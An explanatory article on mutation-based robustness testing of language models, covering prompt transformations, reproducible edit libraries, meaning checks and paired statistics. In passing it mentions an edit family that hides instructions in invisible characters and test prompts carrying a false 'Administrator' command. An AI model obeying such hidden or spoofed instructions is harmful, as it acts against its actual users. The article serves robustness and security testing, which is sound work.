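# Mutation-based robustness testing of language models: comparing original and transformed prompts

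## Why compare a prompt with its own transformed copy

Mutation-based robustness testing measures how far a language model's answers depend on the exact form of its input. A tester edits a prompt by a fixed rule that leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged, runs the same model on both versions, and scores both responses in the same way. The original prompt serves as the control. The edit is a transformation, which researchers also call a "perturbation" or "mutation". The practical motive is that benchmarks consist of clean text, while people type prompts with typos, odd capitals and stray formatting, and edits that a reader would hardly notice can change a model's answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on an IBM software library for such edits, treats this mismatch between benchmarks and ordinary use as the central problem.

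### One question in four forms

Here is a small puzzle, whose correct answer is Carl, with three transformed copies.

| Version | Rule | Text sent to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | No change | Ana is taller than Omar. Omar is taller than Carl. Who is the shortest? Reply with one name. |
| Code fence | Add a line of three backticks above and below, the mark programmers use to set off code | The original text between two such lines |
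| Letter substitution | Replace every "e" with "3" | Ana is tall3r than Omar. Omar is tall3r than Carl. Who is th3 short3st? R3ply with on3 nam3. |
| Reordered premises | Swap the first two sentences | Omar is taller than Carl. Ana is taller than Omar. Who is the shortest? Reply with one name. |

Everything outside the right-hand column stays the same: the model and its version, any standing instructions sent before the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the expected answer, and the marking method. The model might reply "Carl" to the original and "Omar" to the reordered copy, even though the two inputs differ only in the order of two sentences.

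None of the three names in the toy example contains an "e", so the substitution leaves them intact. A rule that replaced "a" with "4" would have turned Carl into C4rl, and a model that copied the new spelling might be marked wrong even if it reasoned just as well. The substitution does garble the instruction to reply with one name, so a wrong answer could come from the change to the puzzle or the change to the instruction. Tran avoids both problems on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by editing only the question and keeping the answer options and the correct answer identical to the byte. Some model answers still changed from correct to incorrect, in one case when the only edit was a doubled space. Tran chose these cases as illustrations, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

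### From original prompt to delta

The test starts from a set of original prompts, usually benchmark items with known answers. A program applies one transformation to each prompt. Ideally the transformation is deterministic, so the same text, parameters and random seed (the number that initializes a random-number generator) always produce the same edited copy, and another laboratory can rebuild the test exactly. A good part of the work is writing the transformation rules and checking that they preserve meaning.

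The model then receives the original and the copy in separate runs. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole common words or fragments of rare ones, and the model processes these tokens rather than letters. "Taller" may become one familiar token and "tall3r" several unusual ones, so an edit that a reader understands immediately can still give the model quite a different sequence.

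Next, a scorer, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each response counts as correct. An automatic scorer usually contains an answer parser, which finds the final answer in the response, such as the name in "The shortest of the three is Carl." The delta is the score on the transformed prompts minus the score on the same original prompts. If a model gets 82 of 100 originals right and 77 of their fenced copies, the delta is −5 percentage points. The comparison uses the same questions because a different hundred might be harder.

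A model's responses to the same prompt can vary even under fixed settings. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that hardware and software details can cause this even when the model always chooses its most probable token. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) took 99,099 comparisons in which the original and the copy had produced conflicting outputs and ran each nine more times. The conflict appeared in at least six of the ten runs for 62% of the comparisons, and in all ten for 28%. Most of the conflicts were therefore not one-off accidents, but a single changed answer from one run is still weak evidence about a transformation, so testers count changes over many items.

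### What a prompt trick leaves open

People also recommend ways to word a prompt, such as offering the model a tip, telling it that your career depends on the answer, or asking it to play an expert. This advice is often shared as a screenshot or a remark, without an author to ask, a model version, an exact rule, or a run of the plain prompt. Someone added the sentence and got a good answer, but the plain prompt might have produced the same one. Even if the added sentence did help, the reason may have little to do with what it says.

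A prompting trick can be turned into a testable transformation with little work. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took the idea of tipping from a social media post and tested five fixed endings for a prompt. One refuses to tip, and the other four offer $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response. Each ending is an exact string that anyone can append to any prompt. The refusal is useful because it mentions tipping without promising anything. If it raised scores as much as the offers did, the promise of money would be an unlikely cause.

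Omitting the unmodified prompt as a control can greatly change how effective a trick seems. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested techniques whose wordings were stated in published papers. They chose 750 questions by hand from five reasoning benchmarks, discarding faulty items, and first measured six models on the unmodified questions. Earlier work had reported an average gain of about 36% from "Let's think step by step", but in this test it changed accuracy by 0% on average. Expert roles and emotional appeals each raised accuracy by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Repeating the question improved accuracy significantly, but only on the two Llama 3 models.

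One explanation for the first result is that newer models already reason in steps without being asked, so the plain prompt would have had the same effect. Vaugrante and colleagues consider this but note that the gain was also missing on GPT-3.5, which often did not reason in steps unprompted. They found a clearer fault in the paper behind emotional prompting. Its headline relative improvement of 115% came from picking the best-performing emotional cue. Averaged over all the cues, the paper's own results showed an improvement of 4.42% on the same family of tasks. These were the models of mid-2024, and the percentages may not carry over to current ones, but reporting only the best variant still overstates the typical gain.

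A control shows whether a trick helps, but not why. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a model write instructions unrelated to the task, removed any that contained task vocabulary (for mathematics, words such as "equation", "number" or "calculate"), and kept those that scored best on practice questions. On fresh questions from seven benchmarks, the largest model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% with these irrelevant instructions, compared with 59.8% with the step-by-step prompt and 68.0% with instructions that a prompt-optimizing program had tuned to each benchmark. On three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions scored slightly below the best alternative. The comparison is with other prompting methods rather than with a bare question, so it is a poor guide to the total gain. But if a sentence about tone or ritual can raise a mathematics score,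 then a higher score after an emotional appeal is no evidence that the emotion caused the improvement, although this inference is common. Testing that explanation requires a comparison with another added sentence of similar length but without the emotion.

Safety tests should use the same control. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends giving the unchanged request as many attempts as the attack gets. However, a control within each study is not enough to compare results between studies. Tran observes that researchers tend to program their own version of each edit, and that small differences between the versions leave the resulting numbers "not directly comparable."

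### Roots in software testing

Testing by comparing pairs of runs is older than language models. To test a program, an engineer normally needs an oracle, a way of knowing whether an output is correct, but often there is none. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Nobody can check by eye that no shorter route exists. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the engineer can swap the start and destination and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even if the engineer doesn't know the correct distance.

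Chen and colleagues intended the method to get more information from tests that a program had already passed. In another of their examples, a faulty search program looks for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports the sixth position. The program wrongly skips an element whenever it moves into the upper half of the list, but in this search the skipped element happened not to matter. New searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, expose the fault because the program finds neither.

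Metamorphic testing, as they named it, depends on a metamorphic relation: a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication,

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the system under test, the x's are two or more inputs, R_in is the relation between the inputs and R_out the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For the puzzle above, R_in is "x₂ contains the premises of x₁ in another order" and R_out is f(x₁) = f(x₂). In this vocabulary the original prompt is the source input and the transformed copy is the follow-up input.

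The relation is less certain in language than in arithmetic. The square of a number must equal the square of its negative, and a program that breaks that rule has a bug. For a program that labels the sentiment of text, Zheng and colleagues propose that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. That seems safe if the labels are positive, neutral and negative, but it fails if the program gives a numerical score, since a competent program ought to rate "excellent" higher. A violated relation can therefore mean a faulty model or a badly chosen relation. When Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of violations by hand, 62% were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that had changed the text too much or too little. For example, one simulated misspelling had turned "capital" into "apitpul".

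*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought metamorphic relations into the routine testing of language systems with CheckList, a method and tool. An invariance test applies an edit that should not affect the output. For example, swapping the place name in a tweet about an airline should not alter its sentiment, but it changed the prediction of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases. A directional test applies an edit that should push the output one way, or at least not the other. When the testers added negative phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets, the same service rated 34.6% of them noticeably more positive. Neither test requires labeled tweets. The three transformations of the puzzle are all invariance tests.

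Mutation-based robustness testing is easy to confuse with fuzzing and classical mutation testing. Fuzzing feeds a program large amounts of random or deliberately damaged input and watches for crashes and similar failures. It can work without expected answers because a crash is a fault whatever the input was. A language model given damaged text seldom crashes but usually produces another fluent reply, so the tester needs a known answer or an expected relation between replies to judge it. Classical mutation testing alters a program to evaluate its tests. For example, an engineer changes a plus sign to a minus sign and runs the existing tests. If they all pass, they are too weak to detect the change. Mutation-based robustness testing evaluates the system itself, leaving it unchanged and altering its input.

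### Consistent answers and correct ones

A tester who knows the correct answers can mark both responses and report whether accuracy rose or fell. If the answers aren't known, the tester can report only whether the two responses agree. This second kind of test is much easier to set up because any text can serve as input, but agreement doesn't show that the responses are correct.

An example from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, the paper on their testing tool, makes the difference concrete. They gave GPT-4o a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, asked which geological features glaciers form, and told it to write "unknown" if the sentence did not contain the answer. On the original text the model replied "unknown". On a copy with random extra spaces it replied "cirque". The two replies conflict, so at least one is wrong, and the tool can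 flag the pair automatically. Finding out which one takes a person or a label. (It was "cirque": the sentence describes where glaciers form and gives no feature that they create.)

In the opposite case, the two replies match but are both wrong, and the test misses the error. Cho and colleagues could estimate how common this is because they ran their relations on labeled datasets. The results below cover roughly 560,000 comparisons across 36 relations, four tasks and three models of the GPT-4 generation.

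| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

The relation flagged only about a quarter of the cases where the original answer was wrong. Some of those "wrong" answers were probably acceptable, since one task asks the model to name the relationship between two people or things. That task often allows several good replies, and the researchers had picked one relationship at random from the several that the dataset provides for each item. But on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the model must choose among three fixed labels, the relation still held in 23% of comparisons even though the original answer was wrong. A check of the original answer alone would have passed the 11% of cases in the lower left, which include some false alarms as well as faults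 that appeared only on the transformed copy.

Even when the correct answers are known, the problem remains if a report gives only the delta. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, in the original wording and in paraphrases. The smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, scored 0.0% on both, so its delta was zero, the best possible result for stability, even though it knew none of the answers. Among models that did know some answers, a small delta could still fail to show many changes on individual questions. Across the study's four benchmarks, average accuracy typically shifted by no more than 5 percentage points, but in the worst case 23% of questions were marked differently in the original wording than in the majority of their paraphrases. A report therefore needs to include the original score and the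 results for individual questions along with the delta.

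## Building transformations that others can repeat

Another laboratory needs the same edits to repeat a test, but researchers have often written theirs into the program that queries the model and marks the answers, where others can't easily extract them. Tran designed perturber only to edit text, leaving other programs to run and score the tested model.

### One edit per call

The library is built on a single function, perturb(text, name, params, seed), which takes a text, the name of one transformation, its settings (such as how many quotation marks to put around the prompt) and a random seed. The catalogue contains 68 named transformations in 11 families.

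| Family | What one of its edits does |
|---|---|
| Control | Returns the text unchanged |
| Word level | Removes the space between two words |
| Character | Puts the whole text in capitals |
| Formatting | Wraps the text in a code fence |
| Schema | Reorders the fields in a JSON Schema, a formal description of the data a model must return |
| Normalization | Turns straight quotation marks into curly ones |
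| Padding | Adds line breaks before and after the text |
| Context | Opens with a phrase of emotional urgency |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the text in plainer language |
| Reasoning | Restates the question with a double negative |
| Adversarial | Hides an instruction in invisible characters |

Eight of the 68 transformations are flagged "out of scope" because they add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task. They remain available for security testing but should be filtered out of robustness tests.

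The control family has one transformation, named "no change", which leaves the prompt as it is. Treating this as a transformation sends the original prompt through the same program as every transformed copy. If that program strips a trailing space or mangles an accent, it does so to both versions, so the damage isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit.

Many edits involve chance. A typo edit, for example, has to pick which letters to change. Before every call, perturber resets its random-number generator, using seed zero if the caller gives none, so the result can't depend on what ran earlier. Tran repeated 63 deterministic edits 20 times across five seeds, and the same seed always gave the same output. (The 63 seem to include some optional edits that the count of 68 leaves out.) The letter-swapping edit in QSTN, another Python library, uses Python's shared generator, so its output varies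 from run to run unless the caller sets the seed beforehand. Even then, any other code that draws a random number in between will change the result.

Seeds don't solve the problem for paraphrases and other rewrites, which perturber gets from a language model, and Tran doesn't promise that these will repeat. The practical remedy is to save and publish the rewritten prompts, so that others can reuse them even if they can't regenerate them. Cho and colleagues had this problem with Hermes 2, the open model that wrote their more complex edits, because it did not accept a seed. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models they tested, so it answered prompts that it had worded itself, which they acknowledge may have introduced a bias.

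An independent version of an edit can also help check the code. perturber has an optional set of ten edits that run the original program from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which measured how such edits affect models on eight standard benchmarks. Tran also wrote a version of each of the ten from scratch, so a tester can run both versions with the same seed and compare the outputs byte by byte.

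### Chaining edits

perturber has no command for applying several edits at once. The caller feeds the output of one call into the next, so the order of the calls is part of the definition of the test. Title case followed by word merge turns "hello world" into "Hello World" and then "HelloWorld". In the reverse order, the merge produces "helloworld", which title case then treats as one word, giving "Helloworld". A report that says only "title case and word merge" leaves the reader to guess which of these the model saw.

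The order of edits can affect a model's scores as well as the prompt's spelling. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and tested the small model Qwen3-8B on them. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single edits did, and reversing the order of the two edits could change the result considerably. They ran each condition once, so run-to-run variation may explain some of the smaller differences between orders.

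### Different edits under the name "typos"

Two edits that both introduce typos can differ substantially. Even within perturber, `typos` disturbs characters inside words, while `realistic_typos` imitates keyboard slips, common misspellings, doubled letters and missed spaces. A third, separately named edit drops apostrophes. HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, has its own edit for typos in Chinese, with settings for the probability of an error and for rare characters, and a switch for whether tone matters.

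The kind of misspelling used makes a measurable difference. Cho and colleagues tested several kinds on the same three models and four tasks, and recorded how often a model's answer changed when it should have stayed the same.

| Edit | Tests in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Replace characters with random ones | 23% |
| Simulate keyboard slips | 21% |
| Simulate misspelled words | 20% |
| Delete characters | 19% |
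| Swap characters | 18% |
| Simulate errors from scanned text | 15% |

A study could call any of these "typos" and report a rate anywhere from 15% to 23% without any difference between the models.

Details that a short description omits can also change the task. QSTN's edit swaps neighbouring characters, including digits, throughout the text with a given probability, so a problem about 12 apples can become one about 21. If the model solves the new problem correctly, a scorer with the old answer key will count the answer as a failure. To repeat such a test, another laboratory needs the code or an exact rule, the settings, the seed, the software version, and a list of the parts of the prompt that the edit must not change.

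### Checking that the meaning survives

A repeatable edit is useful only if it preserves the question's meaning. To test this, Tran asked Llama 3.3 70B three times for each of 313 pairs whether the original and edited texts meant the same thing. The mean same-meaning rate was 0.67 for in-scope edits and 0.15 for out-of-scope edits, which served as a negative control because they change the content.

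A judge could have a high approval rate because the texts had hardly changed. Tran therefore measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. The median was 0.13 for character edits and up to 0.52 for model-written rewrites, so the texts had changed. Tran also considered measuring similarity with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning), but found that it largely followed the judge's verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Edit distance was less strongly correlated with the verdicts, at −0.37, though Tran's description of this as "nearly orthogonal" overstates its independence.

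Scores varied widely around the average of 0.67. Formatting, normalization and padding each scored 1.00, and word-level edits scored 0.74. Character edits and added emotional openings scored low, which Tran attributes to their design. That explanation is fair for the openings, which do change the message. But the low score for character edits may partly reflect errors by the judge, which is itself a language model and may misread the same odd spellings as the model under test. A program can undo some character edits exactly, which proves that they lose no information. Human readers would have to decide whether the others do.

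The judge was also too lenient at least once, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", although the two seem unlikely to have the same answer. All 313 pairs came from only six source texts. Tran presents the result as evidence that the checking procedure works, and warns against using it to rank individual edits. The procedure exposed two defects in the library, which Tran corrected.

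Romanou and colleagues got a much higher figure, 99.8%, with a narrower criterion. An edit passed if the correct answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained the information needed to find it. A model judge checked 100 items for every combination of benchmark and edit. For the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), three experts also labeled 35 items per combination. Much of the gap between 67% and 99.8% probably comes from what the judge was asked. "I'm really eager to know the capital of France" is a different message from "What is the capital of France?", but the answer to both is Paris. The narrower criterion is the relevant one for testing accuracy.

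### Automatic filters and apparent failures

A poor check on meaning can produce most of a test's failures. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained for classification and passed each edited text through two automatic filters. One uses a model of textual entailment, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. It takes the lower of the two directions:

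min(P(original entails edited), P(edited entails original)).

Checking entailment in both directions matters because "The red car stopped" entails "The car stopped", even though the shorter sentence omits the color. The other filter compares how well a language model predicts each text and rejects edits that make the wording much less natural.

In one experiment, the researchers deleted influential words from film reviews and had DistilBERT, a small classifier, label each review as positive or negative. The edits changed its prediction in 17.57% of cases. Counting only edits that passed both filters reduced the figure to 1.71%, removing about nine in ten apparent failures.

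The filters make mistakes in both directions. Human annotators agreed that the correct label had survived in 94.7% of the edits that the entailment filter accepted, but they also approved 66 of the 108 that it rejected, so some of the discarded failures may have been real. Chen and Besenk's own examples of valid edits include changing "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective." The entailment score was 0.65, far above the cutoff of 0.08, yet a classifier could reasonably change its prediction from positive to negative after that edit.

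Model-written edits need a further check, because a model may not make the edit it was asked to make. In *SPARK*, Taherkhani, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite programming problems with 14 kinds of edit. They wanted more varied solutions and so better code, but their quality check is equally useful for robustness tests. Three of the researchers examined 500 of the 12,586 rewrites. GPT-4o had applied the requested edit correctly in 95.4% of these and preserved the meaning in 96.4%, and it had done both in 92.0%.

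The two criteria identify different errors. When the researchers asked for a misleading function name, GPT-4o sometimes chose one that was still close to the task, so only 88.4% of these edits were correct, although all preserved the meaning. When asked to turn statements into questions, GPT-4o always did so, but it preserved the meaning in only 79.6% of cases because some firm requirements became questions that left the details up to the reader. An overall rate of 92% would be a poor guide to either edit. GPT-4o also changed the meaning in a few conversions to capitals or lowercase, which an ordinary program can do exactly.

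### False alarms in a large test

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 distinct relations. They tested 36 of these and found an average failure rate of 18%, where a failure means that the outputs violated the relation.

The failure rate for individual relations ranged from about 0% to 80%. One of the relations near zero requires only that, if A implies B and B implies C, the model must not say that A contradicts C. A model can satisfy that rule with quite poor reasoning. In the relation at 80%, the tester swaps two people or things and the model should name the opposite relationship, as when "parent" should become "child". The models' average rates varied much less, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. An overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester includes.

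The reported failure rate also includes false alarms. Only 62% of the violations that Cho and colleagues inspected were real faults, so the true rate may be nearer 11%. This estimate is rough because they sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, which gave relations that failed rarely as much weight as those that failed often.

Rerunning the tests doesn't remove false alarms caused by bad edits. Of the violations caused by a faulty transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. This makes sense because a text that has lost its meaning will keep getting a different answer. Repetition helps with random variation in the model's output, but it can make a false alarm from a bad edit look more reliable than a real fault.

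Other false alarms came from comparing the model's outputs. For free-form answers, a program scored the similarity of the two outputs and treated anything above 0.8 as equivalent. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the program failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply that meant the same thing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article about the same tests, notes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. Both the edits and the comparison of outputs therefore need to be validated.

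### Measuring the strength of an edit

Edits that preserve meaning can vary in strength, from one typo to a typo in every word, and a test at a single strength would miss how the effect changes. Romanou and colleagues found that adding more typos lowered the accuracy of two large open models fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect even in larger numbers, while adding more quotation marks did more harm.

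Golsefid (2026) built a test with five levels of strength in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. A language model generated seven families of altered versions from 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Automatic checks then tested whether the numbers were intact, the meaning was preserved, and any added material was irrelevant or non-essential. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed.

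A model asked for a strong paraphrase may produce a mild one, so Golsefid assigns most edits a level according to the change in the text they actually made:

change = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T the combined length of the two texts. "Cat" and "cart" share three characters and have a combined length of seven, so the change is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. If the generator aimed for level 3 but the result measures as level 2, the test counts it as level 2.

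This score measures visible change, which can be a poor guide to difficulty. Changing one digit in a 200-character problem scores only 0.005 but may change the answer, so the gates must check numbers separately. Adding irrelevant text as long as the problem itself scores about 0.33, even though the question is unchanged. The levels are also specific to each family, so level 3 for typos and level 3 for added context are not equally severe.

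Golsefid then computes a weighted score called Stability:

Stability = Σ(correctᵢ × changeᵢ) / Σ changeᵢ.

Here correctᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets two lightly edited problems right, each with a change of 0.1, and one heavily edited problem wrong, with a change of 0.4. Its accuracy is 67%, but its Stability is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. A Stability well below accuracy means the failures are concentrated among the most heavily altered texts.

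The collapse point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems. GPT-4o mini got 89.3% of the unedited problems right, so its threshold is about 71.4%. Using a relative threshold makes it possible to compare strong and weak models. However, the threshold doesn't allow for random variation, and a single dip counts as a collapse even if accuracy recovers at the next level.

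The table gives the Stability of four models from 2024 and 2025, with the collapse point in brackets where there was one.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unedited problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typos and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
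| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
| Non-essential padding | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.695 (level 3) | 0.662 (level 3) | 0.709 (level 3) | 0.768 (level 5) |

Paraphrases, noise, formatting and extra context barely affected the two strongest models. A single robustness score would have hidden how the two weaker models differed. GPT-4o mini handled typos but not irrelevant sentences, while Phi-4 mini did the reverse.

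Phi-4 mini scored higher with padding (0.776) than on the unedited problems (0.723). Padding may have helped, but the gates also admitted different numbers of variants across families, so easy problems may be more common in some families than in the original hundred. Comparing the variants only with their matched originals would rule out that explanation.

Accuracy collapsed for all four models under conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a false command from an "Administrator". Golsefid counts only the answer to the original problem as correct, but a model that obeys the conflicting instruction may not have misunderstood the prompt. These transformations test which instruction a model follows, so their results are hard to compare with those for typos.

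The unanswerable questions are a deliberate exception to preserving meaning, since the correct response changes from a number to a refusal or a warning. Their five "levels" are five types of question. Models recognized missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When a problem had an impossible premise, the three commercial models recognized this in only 7% to 8% of cases, and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Because the impossible-premise questions are at level 5, they account for much of the sharp fall in overall accuracy at that level, which for o4-mini was from 0.98 on the unedited problems to 0.65. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy curve might conclude that the model can't handle heavily edited text, even though it handled nearly all of it well.

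### Choosing edits when runs are costly

Running all 68 of perturber's transformations on 1,000 prompts takes 68,000 model runs, not counting repetitions, chained transformations or different strengths. Producing the edits can also be slow. In Chen and Besenk's experiments, a rule-based edit took about 0.22 seconds to make and check, while a model-written one took 4.71 seconds. But human annotators found 74.1% of the model-written word removals both natural and faithful to the label, compared with 19.3% of simple deletions.

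Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, treat the choice of metamorphic relations as an optimization problem, looking for a group that exposes many failures while using few input and output tokens. To avoid rewarding edits that destroy the text, they multiply the failure rate by the similarity between the original and edited versions. A moderate edit with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29, while a destructive one with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07.

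Hyun and colleagues started with 240 relations and allowed combinations of up to four. A genetic algorithm creates many groups of relations, keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats. They compared four such algorithms with random search on sentiment analysis and summarization, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. All four beat random search. MOEA/D scored best but needed 12 to 18 hours for one search on sentiment analysis, about three times as long as the others, and a simpler genetic algorithm scored nearly as well. One search used roughly 3.5 million tokens, so the effort is worthwhile only if testers will use the selected group many times.

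Three edits kept appearing in the best groups: replacing letters with digits, substituting synonyms and adding random words. The researchers call them "silver bullets", but in Cho and colleagues' tests, replacing letters with digits changed the answer in only 11% of cases, one of the lower rates among their character edits. The models, tasks and exact rules differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. A selection of edits that works well on one model needs at least a small trial on another.

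A group of edits chosen because they cause failures will overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use. That is acceptable when the aim is to find faults to fix. To estimate a failure rate, testers should choose the edits before seeing any results, for example by taking a few from each relevant family or by matching the errors their users make. Selecting edits on one set of prompts and reporting results on another removes the part of the overestimate that is due to chance, but the selected edits will still be harsher than average.

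## The outcome matrix and the size of a difference

After choosing a set of edits, the tester runs the model on every version of every prompt and records the results in an outcome matrix. The matrix has one row per test item and one column per version, with the original in the first column. Each cell holds 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues give an example that would fill a single row in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024). They gave Llama 2 13B a passage on calculus and asked "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" The model wrongly answered yes. It gave the same answer when they capitalized the first letter and when they used either of two paraphrases. But it correctly answered no when they capitalized the first letter and left off the question mark, and when they put the whole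 question in capitals. With the original first, the row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

Here is a small invented matrix with four items.

| Item | Original | Code fence | Capitals | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The column deltas are −25 points for the code fence, 0 for capitals and −50 for typos. The rows show that items 1 and 4 never change, so the whole effect comes from items 2 and 3.

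### Two drops of five points

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 items right on the original prompts and 150 right after a transformation. The delta is −5 percentage points, but different patterns of change can produce it.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 135 | 148 |
| Broken | 25 | 12 |
| Repaired | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong on both versions | 25 | 38 |
| Delta | −5 points | −5 points |
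| Paired standard error | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −11.2 to +1.2 | −8.6 to −1.4 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.15 | 0.013 |

The standard error estimates how far the delta would typically move if the tester drew another 200 questions of the same kind. A tester who had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as scores on separate sets of questions, which gives √(0.8 × 0.2/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 4.2 points, in both cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working from the difference on each question instead. A broken item counts as −1, a repaired item as +1 and an unchanged item as 0. With b broken and c repaired items out of n,

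delta = (c − b)/n,

standard error = √{[(b + c)/n − ((c − b)/n)²]/n}.

For case A this is √[(0.2 − 0.0025)/200], or about 3.1 points, and for case B √[(0.07 − 0.0025)/200], or about 1.8. Miller's version divides by n − 1 when computing the variance, which hardly matters with 200 items. Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, which cancels out much of the variation between questions.

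McNemar's test (1947) uses only the items that changed. If the edit does not affect average accuracy, a changed item is as likely to have broken as to have been repaired, like a coin toss with heads for broken. In case B, 12 of the 14 changed items broke. Fourteen tosses can come out in 16,384 ways, 106 of which have at least 12 heads. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of 212/16,384, or about 0.013. In case A, 25 heads in 40 tosses is much less surprising. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version, without the doubling, to detect only losses. The two-sided version is the safer default for prompt edits because they often help.

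So the case with fewer changed answers gives the stronger evidence of a drop. The model is less stable in case A, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 1. That interval includes zero, which doesn't prove the edit harmless. To show that it is, the tester should set a margin in advance, say 2 points either way, and check that the whole interval fits inside it. If a fifth of the answers change, as in case A, this takes about 1,900 items even when the measured delta is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind.

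Items whose marks never change use up model runs without adding evidence of a difference. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its word choice, and 5,604 questions got the same mark every time. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model. Removing the unchanging items saves money if the aim is to detect a difference, but it would inflate an estimate of the difference's size, since the same number of broken items among half as many questions doubles the delta.

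### Relative drops and effect sizes

Researchers also report the performance drop rate, the fall in accuracy as a fraction of the original accuracy:

performance drop rate = 1 − transformed score/original score.

In the example, the relative drop is 1 − 0.75/0.80, or 6.25%. It can make a loss easier to grasp, because losing 5 points is more serious for a model that started at 10% than for one that started at 80%.

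Ackerman and colleagues object that the measure treats gains and losses differently. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a drop rate of 87.5%, while the reverse gives −700%, so a few large gains can dominate an average. The rate is also undefined when the original score is zero and the transformed score isn't. Computing it separately for each item therefore excludes every repaired item, and they note that leaving out the undefined values can bias the average. In case A, the 25 broken items would each have a rate of 1 and the 15 repaired items would be excluded, giving an average of 25/185, or 13.5%. In case B, which has the same net loss, the average would be 12/198, or 6.1%.

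Their alternative is Cohen's h, an established measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √(transformed score) − 2 arcsin √(original score).

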